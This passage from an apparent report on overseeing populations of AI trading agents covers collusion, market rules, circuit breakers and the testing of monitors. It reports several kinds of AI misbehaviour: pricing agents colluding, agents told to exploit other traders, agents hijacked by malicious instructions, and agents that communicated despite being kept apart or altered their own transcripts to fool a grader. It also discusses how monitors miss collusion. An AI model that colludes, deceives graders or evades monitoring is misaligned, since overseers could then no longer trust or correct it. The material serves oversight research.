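Average regret may go to zero too slowly to be useful. In tests of 500 rounds, where GPT-4o was given running totals instead of the full history, its regret grew roughly as T^0.85 on one type of random data, compared with T^0.6 for a standard algorithm. If regret in the stag hunt were T^0.85 instead of √T, the guarantee after 10,000 rounds would allow an agent to hunt hare in half of all rounds, up from a tenth. This calculation extends the trend far beyond the data, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on the rate of learning.

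The agent's performance also depends on how its software presents the history. On one sequence designed to defeat simple learners, GPT-4 did far better with the full history than with a summary. The marketplace operator wouldn't know which of the two another firm's agent used.

Those models are now old, but newer ones may have the same problem. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) reviews recent work and concludes that minimising regret is still unsolved for current language models. It studies training that rewards low regret directly. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) examines when ordinary training, which teaches a model to predict text, is compatible with low regret.

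A more capable agent isn't necessarily a no-regret learner, either. Suppose the three paper buyers have secretly agreed to stop at €92, although a pallet is worth €100 to each of them. Each buyer builds up regret by keeping to the agreement, because it could have won more orders by bidding €93 every week if the others' bids had stayed the same. It keeps to the agreement because the others would retaliate, which the definition of regret doesn't take into account. The steering theorems therefore don't cover the cartel. They would cover buyers who stopped at €92 because the paper was worth no more than that to them, since those buyers would have no regret.

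*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that, under certain assumptions, reasoning agents eventually reach a Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Agents in such an equilibrium take future retaliation into account, and they can form a cartel. There is some evidence that models think ahead in this way. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six model setups in four games where each player gains by not cooperating. On a scale from 0% (what players earn if nobody cooperates) to 100% (what they earn if everybody does), the models averaged 7% in single games and 59% when the same players met repeatedly. These repeated games lasted only five rounds on average, so they are weak evidence about long-run regret.

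*CoopEval* provides better evidence that agents respond to payments. In one version of the games, players could propose contracts to pay one another for particular actions, then vote on which to use. Average earnings rose to 80%. Across the experiments, the models explained most of their choices at least partly in terms of their own gain. An agent that can work out its best response by reading a payment rule may not need thousands of rounds to learn it.

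However, Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points and stated all the payoffs clearly. The contracts also moved money between players, whereas a mediator adds money from outside. The gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% and GPT-4o only 45%, so better negotiators may capture much of the benefit.

Some models also failed to respond to clear incentives. Contracts didn't solve a stag hunt for GPT-4o or the small open model Qwen3-30B, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated for them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best whatever the others did, but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". An agent that did this in a fixed share of rounds would keep losing the mediator's bonus and never become a no-regret learner.

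The marketplace operator's plan requires firms to declare which models their agents use, so the operator could test a payment rule on its own copies of those models before offering it to customers. The copies would lack the firms' private instructions, which might make an agent value something other than the payment. The operator would still need a small trial with real agents and a way to tell whether the payments had caused any change.

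## Changing rules, connections and speed limits

Payments work well only if the mediator knows roughly what each agent earns. An overseer can also change the conditions under which all the agents interact, such as which agents may join, which others they may contact, how fast they may act and who can stop them.

### Market rules and sandboxes

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Somebody may design such an economy, or it may emerge because many people happen to deploy agents. It is permeable to the extent that it and the outside economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, on the current path, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident, so a crash among agents could spread to ordinary businesses. The marketplace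 of 200 purchasing agents is designed, but it is permeable because its agents spend real money and its suppliers ship real paper.

A second paper from the same group, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes rules for a designed market.

- To enter, an agent needs an identifier that nobody can forge, tied to a verified legal owner. The same applies to any agent it creates. It must also meet minimum safety standards, such as resistance to malicious inputs.
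- An agent's reputation depends on its past conduct, and one that breaches trust quickly loses its credentials. Before taking on high-stakes work, it deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- For audits, the market keeps a log of transactions and decisions that allows additions but no changes.
- Agents reach outside data through approved gateways instead of the open web, and people check payments and other outputs before they take effect outside.

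The last rule is the hardest to apply. The marketplace's reviewers have time to read about 3% of its purchases, so they could approve only the largest orders in advance. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the volume of requests could overwhelm human reviewers. They also describe a "leakage problem": the market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel through which it does so can also let harm out.

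Strict rules can also drive away careful firms. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, it may lose business to agents without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, but note that the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate beforehand.

The operator could also limit connections by dividing the market into compartments, with a monitored gateway between them. If it split the 200 agents into ten groups of 20, the number of pairs that could interact directly would fall from 19,900 to 1,900. But agents in smaller groups may collude more easily. In the pricing experiment described earlier, three agents colluded far more successfully than five. A compartment with three paper buyers might therefore be worse for suppliers than an open market.

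These are still proposals. Tomašev and colleagues call for building and evaluating prototypes, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

### Published penalties in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of market rule. They simulated a Cournot market, in which two firms run by language models decide each round how much of two products to make, and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. The firms can't exchange messages, but an earlier study by Lin and colleagues found that such agents tend to divide the market, with each taking over one product.

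In Lin and colleagues' study, the demand curve makes it profitable for firms to divide the market. The price of each product is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit the two firms make of it. If each firm responds as well as it can to the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price of each product rises from about $63 to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more.

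Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a penalty deters collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the gain from colluding. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which would deter collusion if p were at least 56%.

A governance graph sets out the penalties. It is a public file that lists the standings a firm can have, the permitted moves between them and the reasons for each move. A firm can go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can later regain its standing. One program checks each round's output for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program applies the penalties, but can make only the moves listed in the file. Fines rise from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

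The researchers compared this system with two alternatives, one with no rules and one in which each firm's prompt prohibited collusion. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms specialised and dominated products beyond the competitive level.

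| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph reduced the average score in all six pairings. The written prohibition had mixed effects. It lowered the score for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The software took enforcement action in all but nine of the 90 runs, issuing a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

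The score overstates how much the rules helped customers, because it measures the same behaviour that the software penalised. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would still be $70 and each firm would earn $1,500, more than it would earn by competing. The run would still score 0, although a separate check for firms whose outputs stay too similar might catch it. Profits did fall by 16%, but partly because of fines.

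It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the penalties, because firms under the governance graph also received a notice every round with their current standing and advice to diversify. No group in the main comparison received these notices without the fines.

The marketplace operator could apply a similar rule using only public data. Because the rule penalises an outcome, the operator wouldn't have to find out whether the three paper buyers had a secret agreement. But it would also penalise three honest buyers who had each read the same price index, and they could avoid the fine only by bidding more than they thought they should pay.

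The two groups disagree about how much agents should know. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the rules so that firms can respond to them and auditors can check them. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring to prevent agents from gaming it. The experiment suggests a compromise, because its notices to firms described the behaviour the software was monitoring and the penalties, but the published examples don't include the numerical thresholds.

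### Changing a convention through a few agents

Some group behaviour persists only because everyone expects it to. If most purchasing agents quote prices without delivery, a new agent will do the same to avoid confusion, even if including delivery would work equally well. An overseer may be able to change such a convention by adding a few agents that always follow a different one.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. In each round, the software picks two agents at random and each chooses a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same name and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember only their last few rounds, and nobody tells them they belong to a larger group. With every model tested, groups of 24 agents settled on a single name.

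The groups favored some names over others, even when a single agent showed no preference. With the names Q and M, for instance, a Llama-3.1 agent with no memory chose each about half the time, but all 40 groups settled on M. The preference appeared only after the agents had some history. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time.

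Ashery and colleagues tested what it took to overturn a convention by adding committed agents, which always used one name, to groups that all used the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the whole group. The "stronger" name is the one that groups tended to choose when they started afresh.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the weaker name | Needed to overturn the stronger name |
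|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

A threshold of zero means that Llama-3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without any outside pressure. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25%.

If the same shares applied to the marketplace, and leaving aside the oldest model, the operator would need 25 to 83 committed agents among 200 to overturn a strong convention, but might need only about four to overturn a weak one. The operator would have to test copies of the firms' models to find out which case applied.

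An attacker could use the same method. A firm with ten agents already controls 5% of the marketplace, and a supplier that wanted to hide delivery charges could try to make prices without delivery the norm. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could also take over other people's agents by feeding them malicious instructions. Entry rules make it harder to create extra agents, but they don't protect existing agents from being hijacked. Committed agents may be easy to spot, however, because they never switch names, even after repeated failures. Ordinary Llama-3.1 agents switched 97% of the time after one failed match.

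The numbers are only a rough guide. The agents were choosing between letters, the models date from 2024 or earlier, each group used one model, and the results for Llama-3-70B come from three runs. The agents met at random, whereas in a real network the position of the committed agents would matter as well as their number. The agents also had no stake in which name won. A few committed agents would find it harder to change behaviour that earns the others money.

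Critics have argued that these results are equivalent to data leakage, meaning the models may be repeating patterns from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this criticism but accepts that more work is needed. In the original paper, groups still developed a shared preference when the names were random strings of characters. For an overseer, the explanation matters less than whether the same models would behave this way again.

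### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

An overseer can also divide decisions among agents so that no single agent's mistake causes harm. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) define an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point before it occurred, that agent could have guaranteed a safe outcome whatever the others did. A process has k-oversight if every possible harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

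Their simplest example of two-oversight has three lakes and six factories. The factories take turns, and each must dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes next to it. Each lake has four factories on its shore, and its fish die only if all four dump there. Two agents, Pink and Purple, choose for the first three factories and the last three, respectively.

Pink can send its three loads to three different lakes. Only two of Purple's factories border any one lake, so no lake can then receive more than three loads, and the fish survive. Purple can do the same with its own three loads, whatever Pink has done. If fish die, either agent alone could have prevented it, so both are responsible.

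Two-oversight is impossible with only three factories if two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake. The first factory can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. If the first uses A and the second uses C, the third will kill fish whichever lake it chooses. To guarantee safety once the first factory has acted, one agent would have to decide for both remaining factories, which leaves no second agent able to guarantee it too. Mohsen and Naumov show that no other division of the decisions works either.

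Whether k-oversight is possible depends on how many avoidable mistakes it takes before harm becomes certain. It must take at least k, and in the three-factory process it takes only one. If a process meets this condition, k agents are enough. The overseer gives one agent every decision that comes up when harm is one mistake away, a second agent every decision that comes up when harm is two mistakes away, and so on. Harm can then occur only if every agent makes a mistake.

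Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. However, its running time depends on the number of possible situations, which can be huge. For example, 30 yes-or-no decisions can unfold in more than a billion ways.

The same count shows that a single mistake is enough to cause harm in the process that passed the price bulletin from researcher to checker to writer. This is true however the firm assigns the jobs, because the writer acts last and can invent a price. To achieve two-oversight, the firm would have to change the process, for example by having another agent check the finished bulletin.

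An agent that can prevent harm may not do so. The theory assumes that agents can see every decision made so far and know where each choice could lead, which isn't true of most agents in the marketplace. Two agents on the same model may also make the same mistake, and agents may be unwilling to stop one another. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the investigators found no agent that alerted a person.

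### Slowing, pausing and isolating agents

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Tomašev and colleagues cite it in *Virtual Agent Economies* as a warning about markets that move faster than people can respond. During the crash, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.

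A circuit breaker like this one interrupts a cycle in which each sale sets off more sales, and gives other traders time to notice that prices are unusually low. It doesn't remove whatever started the cycle, so prices may fall again afterwards.

Deciding when to halt trading is difficult. Suppose the marketplace normally receives 30 orders every ten minutes. Once a year, a false report of a paper shortage starts a rush in which agents see others ordering and order more themselves, so the number of orders doubles every ten minutes. Each excess order costs €100. Harmless rushes also happen, for example when firms spend the rest of their annual budgets, and halting trading during one costs €4,000 in delayed deliveries. The operator checks every ten minutes and stops trading if orders have reached a chosen multiple of the normal number.

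| Halt trading at | Needless halts a year | Cost of needless halts | Excess orders before the real halt | Cost of excess orders | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 50 | €200,000 | 30 | €3,000 | €203,000 |
| 4 times normal | 10 | €40,000 | 120 | €12,000 | €52,000 |
| 8 times normal | 2 | €8,000 | 330 | €33,000 | €41,000 |
| 16 times normal | 0 | €0 | 780 | €78,000 | €78,000 |

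The cheapest threshold here is eight times normal. If false reports caused three rushes a year instead of one, the cheapest would be four times normal, which would cost €76,000 compared with €107,000 for eight. Real crises are rare, so an operator will seldom know how many to expect.

A milder response makes an early trigger cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with higher fees or rate limits for particular agents or parts of the market, and pausing all non-essential activity only if that fails. If a rate limit at four times normal stopped the rush and cost only €500 when it wasn't needed, the total would be €17,000 a year.

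Rate limits can also be permanent. If each agent could place only one order every ten minutes, the 200 agents could never place more than 200 orders in any ten minutes, or about seven times the normal number. A firm could get round this by starting more agents, so the limit should apply to the firm as a whole.

Quarantine cuts off suspect agents and lets the others continue. Tomašev and colleagues propose triggering it automatically if, for example, an agent uses too much computing power or creates new agents too fast. The overseer has to act before the problem spreads. If each agent deals with five others, a malicious instruction could reach 25 agents within two steps and 105 within three, more than half the marketplace.

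Isolating the leaders may not be enough. The Hugging Face attack continued into the next day after its main coordinators had stopped.

A full shutdown has to cover any work the agent has passed to others, so the overseer needs a record of the delegation chain. The overseer also needs to choose a safe moment, because an agent stopped after cancelling a contract with one paper supplier but before signing with another could leave its firm without paper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for procedures for safely resuming work after a mistaken shutdown.

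### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It works for records that the overseer controls, such as bids, account balances and orders that nobody has yet acted on. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled many of the trades made at the most extreme prices.

It fails once an action has consequences outside those records. Suppose an agent orders 50 pallets of paper at 10:00 because of a false price. The supplier ships them at 10:30, and at 10:40 another of the firm's agents cancels the contract with the firm's usual supplier. At 11:00 the operator can delete the order, but the paper is already on a lorry and the usual supplier may have sold its stock to someone else. Refunding the buyer would only move the loss to the supplier that shipped the paper. Leaked information is even harder to recover. A company can replace a stolen password, but can't take back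 files that an intruder has copied.

An overseer can instead delay actions that would be hard to reverse. In the example of the false shortage, trading stops when it reaches eight times its normal level, 30 minutes after the rush begins. If orders became binding only after 30 minutes, the operator could still cancel all 330 excess orders. But honest buyers would then have to wait half an hour for every urgent order.

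### Rules for the group or safety for each agent

People disagree about how much these rules add to making each agent safe. Tomašev and colleagues point out that developers designed most safety methods for a single powerful system, although groups can behave harmfully in ways that nobody could predict from the individual agents. *Regulating AI Agents* argues similarly that laws for individual models and systems are likely to miss risks that arise when companies put agents to use, and that responsibility is split among too many parties to assign easily. Changing the rules may also be an overseer's only option. The marketplace operator can't retrain agents that belong to 20 firms, but it can change the terms on which they trade.

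But rules affect only what the overseer can observe and enforce. Capable agents may also find ways around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they communicated despite being kept apart. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that market rules depend on the properties of the agents taking part, so they would require each agent to meet safety standards before it enters the market.

In the Cournot experiment, penalties worked better than a written prohibition in the prompt. But a prompt is one of the weakest ways to make an agent safe, and a model trained not to collude might have done much better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using the warnings and fines as feedback in training, so penalties and training could support each other.

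Combining market rules with agents' own safeguards helps less if both fail in the same cases. If market rules miss 20% of harmful acts, agents' own safeguards miss 10%, and the failures are independent, 2% will get past both. If the agents that ignore their training are also the ones that evade the rules, as many as 10% could get through.

Population rules seem most useful when agents collectively cause harm without meaning to, such as when many assistants exhaust a shared service. They are least reliable against agents that attack the monitoring. An overseer dealing with such agents depends much more on the safety of each one.

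### Central or shared control

How much control an overseer can centralise depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation runs every agent and has authority over them all. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and none of them controls the others' agents. The third is the open internet, where there is no central authority. The marketplace is an example of the second setting. Its operator can pause trading, but only the firms can stop the agents that run on their own computers.

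Central control is faster in an emergency. If a pause required all 20 firms to act, and each had a 95% chance of responding within ten minutes, there would be only a 36% chance that all of them responded in time. But a mistake at the centre stops everyone, and an attacker who captures the central controls gains power over the whole market. The operator may also have its own interests. If it earns a fee on every order, for example, it may prefer not to halt a rush. The firms know their own agents better and are more likely to find a safe point to stop them.

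Giving every firm the power to halt the whole market would avoid relying on the operator's judgement, but firms might use it needlessly. If each did so once a year, the 20 halts would cost €80,000, nearly twice the total cost of the best threshold in the earlier example. It makes more sense for the operator to control market-wide pauses and for each firm to control its own agents, with an independent body reviewing the operator's decisions.

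Even a competent marketplace operator can't decide alone how closely agents are tied to the wider economy. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem because the outcome depends on many organisations' choices. An operator that imposed long delays and strict entry rules might lose customers to a rival that didn't, unless a public authority held both to the same rules.

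## Testing whether the oversight works

To find out how many failures its monitors miss, the marketplace operator has to plant some failures and count how many the monitors catch. It also has to compare the market with and without each rule, which is difficult when agents affect one another.

### Planting known failures

The operator could build a test population from copies of the models that firms declare. It might secretly tell three agents to stop bidding at €92, or have one agent pass on a false price. The people running the monitor shouldn't know which agents it chose.

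*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template. The team ran five multi-agent applications on the same inputs with and without planted faults, such as a slow tool, a task sent to the wrong agent, or a safety check that passed a request it should have blocked. They collected 250 faulty traces, covering ten kinds of fault, and 25 clean ones. They removed anything that would give a fault away, then compared each faulty trace with the clean run on the same input to check that the fault had taken effect. Without that check, a planted fault that never took effect would count as one the monitor missed. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records traces and plants faults at chosen points.

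Zhang and colleagues tested five language models as detectors. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right kind of fault as its first guess in 24.8% of cases, compared with 9% for random guessing. Naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong. The smallest model recognised only 1 of the 25 clean runs as clean, and it suspected one fault, in which an oversized response overloads an agent's context, even in unrelated cases. Its higher score on that fault therefore may not mean it was better at detecting it. It listed the fault among its top three guesses in 8 of 25 cases, while DeepSeek-v4-pro never did.

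The operator should therefore fix the false-alarm rate before it measures recall. Its reviewers can handle a rate of about 3% at most. It would set the monitor's threshold using one set of harmless cases, then measure recall and false alarms on fresh cases. Small tests give imprecise estimates of both. A monitor that correctly clears 24 of 25 harmless cases could have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, the operator would need about 100 harmless cases without a single false alarm. If the monitor catches 18 of 20 planted failures, its true recall could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow that range to between 82% and 95%.

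The timing of the planted failures also affects the measured detection rate. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports detection rates of 38% and 57% in two sets of runs at the same false-alarm rate. Runs in the first set had a median of four steps left after the fault, compared with eight in the second. Among runs with similar numbers of remaining steps, the rates were 53% and 56%.

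### Harmless coordination and unfamiliar failures

If the harmless test cases include only agents that act independently, a monitor can score well by flagging any agents whose actions are correlated. The operator should therefore include harmless cases in which agents read the same price index, agents run on the same model, or firms openly combine orders to fill a lorry.

Suppose the marketplace's 10,000 weekly traces form about 3,300 groups of three, and a monitor flags 1% of groups whose agents act independently. If a tenth of all groups share a price index and the monitor flags 40% of those, it raises about 163 false alarms a week instead of 33. Reading them would take 122 hours, but the reviewers have 75.

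Monitors that look inside a model need a similar control. Mohsin and Rahman tested activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (its internal numerical states), and included agents that refused an instruction to collude. A probe that merely detected the instruction would flag those agents too.

The operator also needs to know how the monitor handles failures it wasn't designed to catch. The operator could leave one kind of failure out while developing the monitor, test on that kind, and repeat this for each kind. The results should be reported separately for each kind, because an average can hide one that the monitor misses entirely. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one model, Qwen3-14B, had the right answer among its top three guesses in 35% of cases overall, including all 25 cases of a failed tool but only one of the 25 cases of a bypassed safety check.

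Real colluders may also adapt to the monitor. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to test controls against groups of agents that try to subvert them. For the marketplace, that would mean giving a team of attackers a description of the monitor and a few weeks to find a way around it.

### Withholding logs step by step

To learn which records are worth their cost, the operator can run the monitor on the same planted failures while hiding more and more of the logs. Each time, it has to retune the monitor to the same false-alarm rate. Suppose it plants 100 colluding groups and gets these results:

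| Records the monitor can use | Colluding groups caught |
|---|---|
| Trades, agents' inputs and message records | 80 |
| Trades and inputs | 74 |
| Trades and message records | 72 |
| Trades only | 30 |

Hiding either the inputs or the message records alone makes little difference, because each partly replaces the other, but hiding both eliminates 50 of the 80 detections. An operator that removed only one kind of record at a time might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. Six kinds of record give 64 combinations to test, but the operator can test them all on stored traces without rerunning the agents.

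*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) notes that records good enough for detecting a failure may not be good enough for finding the step where it began. Tests on TraceElephant suggest that agents' inputs are especially valuable for attributing failures. Agents' written reasoning is worth testing separately, because *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors that read it generally did better than monitors that saw only actions. The paper warns, however, that this advantage may not survive changes in training.

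The design of a test can determine its result. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports that standard logs captured 25% of the relevant information and enhanced logs captured 75%. But the researchers chose in advance what each kind of log would contain, and they acknowledge that this choice produced the gap. A useful test would measure how many more failures the monitor catches with the enhanced logs than with the standard ones.

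The operator should also hide whole agents from the monitor, because it has logs from only 120 of the 200. If three colluding agents were selected at random, the operator would have only a 21% chance of having logs from all three. A monitor that needs all three logs would therefore catch at most about a fifth of such groups, however well it did with complete records. The missing agents aren't random, since firms decide whether to share logs, so hiding all of a firm's agents together would be more realistic.

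### Why ordinary A/B tests mislead

An A/B test applies a change to a random half of the participants and compares them with the other half. Suppose suppliers also use agents to sell on the marketplace, demand is fixed, and each agent sells 50 pallets of paper a week. The operator caps how many offers half of the agents can make. The capped agents' sales fall to 40 pallets each and the others' rise to 60, because buyers go to whichever agent has an offer open. The test shows a loss of 20 pallets per capped agent. But if the operator capped every agent, buyers would still need the same amount of paper, so each agent would still sell 50 pallets.

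The test misleads because of interference, which means that one participant's outcome depends on what treatment others receive. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes four effects that Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined in 2008 for such cases. For the capped sellers, they are:

| Effect | Comparison | Pallets a week |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Capped and uncapped agents when half are capped | 40 − 60 = −20 |
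| Indirect | Uncapped agents when half are capped and when none are | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| Total | Capped agents when half are capped, and agents when none are | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Overall | All agents on average when half are capped and when none are | 50 − 50 = 0 |

An A/B test measures only the direct effect. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) explains that assuming no interference means setting the indirect effect to zero, which makes the direct and total effects equal. The overall effect is closest to what the operator wants, but *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) cautions that it is defined only for a particular way of assigning the treatment. In this example, average sales stay the same whether half the agents are capped or all of them are, but another rule could easily have no effect at one level and a large effect at the other.

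One solution is to randomise whole clusters of agents. If the 200 purchasing agents fell into 20 groups of ten that bought different products, the operator could apply a new rule to ten groups and compare them with the other ten. In a two-stage design, the operator first assigns each group a share of agents to treat, such as none, half or all, then picks the agents at random within each group. The half-treated groups show how much the rule affects agents that aren't subject to it.

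This approach assumes partial interference, which *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) defines as effects that don't cross group boundaries. Effects would cross if a firm's paper agent and toner agent shared a budget. According to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), the usual calculation of the margin of error needs a further assumption, such as that the share of treated agents matters but not which ones are treated. One very large buyer could make that false. The main drawback is lower precision. If outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, then 200 agents in groups of ten provide about as much information as 36 independent agents.

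If the market doesn't divide into separate groups, the operator can switch the rule on for everyone in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others. This assumes the effects of one week don't carry over into the next. Suppose agents normally place 100 orders a week and the operator tests a fee. In weeks with the fee, agents put off ten orders until it is gone, so the operator sees 90 orders with the fee and 110 without. The apparent loss of 20 orders a week wouldn't occur under a permanent fee, because agents would have no reason to wait.

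Longer periods reduce this problem, as does leaving out data from the first days after each switch. If agents take two days to adjust, a test with weekly periods loses 29% of its data this way. Alternation takes months and works badly for anything that agents remember. A firm that has been fined may stay cautious after the fines stop, and a new naming convention may outlast the agents that introduced it.

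### What current testbeds allow

In a simulation, a researcher can avoid these compromises by copying the whole market and changing one thing in the copy. *Magentic Marketplace*, an open-source simulator that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built at Microsoft, has run markets with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. In its best-known result, customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. An overseer that saw only completed sales might mistake this advantage for better prices or quality. However, the data are synthetic, and the agents don't learn from one transaction to the next.

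*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which 100 agents bought and sold second-hand goods for 30 days. The simulator recorded each item's owner and condition. The researchers then copied the market, put a different model in charge of 20 of the agents, and ran each copy for another seven days. In some copies, they told those 20 agents to exploit other traders, for example by listing goods they didn't own.

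| | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed deals that the platform recorded as completed | 86% | 83% |
| Test agents' agreed sales that completed although the item was unavailable or its condition overstated | 15.4% | 33.4% |

The average rate of bad sales more than doubled, but an operator that tracked completed deals would have seen almost no change. The increase varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14% to 55%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13% to 16%.

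Some failures were visible only across several negotiations, because each negotiation could look reasonable on its own. When Wang and colleagues gave the agents sales targets and deadlines, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break any rules. The simulated platform doesn't reserve an item once a seller accepts an offer, and doing so would probably prevent many of these cases. The study ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once.

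*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for collusion in teams of agents that schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients. It gives two agents a private channel and compares the results with those of a team that has only a public one. Without any instruction to collude, the pair gained an advantage with 11 of 19 models, but a language model that read the messages gave a clearly higher collusion score for only two. This might mean that reading messages misses collusion, but 11 of 19 is weak evidence on its own, because about half the models would show some advantage by chance even if the channel had no effect. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. A second public channel would be a useful control.

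### How simulated populations differ from real ones

Most of the teams in *Colosseum* use a single model, and its measurements assume that the overseer already knows which agents might be colluding. In *BazaarBench*, 80 of the 100 agents run on one model, and there are no real goods or disputes. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) notes that the choice of model can bias a simulation. Firms in real markets also change their agents' instructions after a loss, which seven simulated days can't capture. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded real goods for people over a week, is closer to a real market, but planting serious failures in a market like that would be risky.

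Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Nakamura and colleagues didn't measure this, although they used realistic, interactive tasks, which agents were less likely to recognise as tests in earlier work. An agent that suspects a test might behave better than usual, making the market look safer than it is. It might also try to cheat, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they altered their own transcripts to fool a grader.

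The operator could train a simple program to tell test traces from live ones. If the program succeeds, the agents may be able to tell them apart too. The operator could also insert failures into copies of real logs, where no agent can notice them, but then the other agents can't react to them either. A small live test would avoid both problems. If the suppliers agreed and were compensated, the operator could run three buying agents of its own that hold their bids at €92, and see whether its reviewers noticed.

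Any test result will eventually go out of date. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that current oversight methods rely on properties of today's AI systems that could degrade. The operator should therefore repeat its tests whenever many firms change models.

### What an outside judge should ask for

- The false-alarm rate that the operator chose before the test, and the number of harmless cases it used to check it.
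- Recall for each kind of planted failure, with margins of error and proof that the failures took effect.
- Separate results for harmless coordination, for kinds of failure left out of the monitor's development, and for attackers who knew how the monitor worked.
- Recall with only the logs that the operator really has, and with different combinations of records removed.
- For each rule or payment, a comparison of whole groups or periods, with evidence on spillovers between them.
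- A comparison of agents' behaviour in the test and in the live market.
- The date of the test, the models it covered, and every result, including the bad ones.

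## What no overseer can recover or control from the available observations

A monitor may miss planted failures because it overlooks evidence in the records or because the records don't contain enough evidence. EMFA found the responsible step in Who&When's short logs about three times as often as earlier methods that used the same model and logs, so the earlier methods must have overlooked evidence that was there. But if a secret agreement and a shared price index leave identical records, no future tool will be able to tell them apart from those records alone.

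Even a limit that holds in principle depends on what the overseer records and what it can do, just as the impossibility results for payments depend on the mediator's budget. The operator may be able to remove the limit by changing what the overseer records or what it can do.

### Faults that never show in the records

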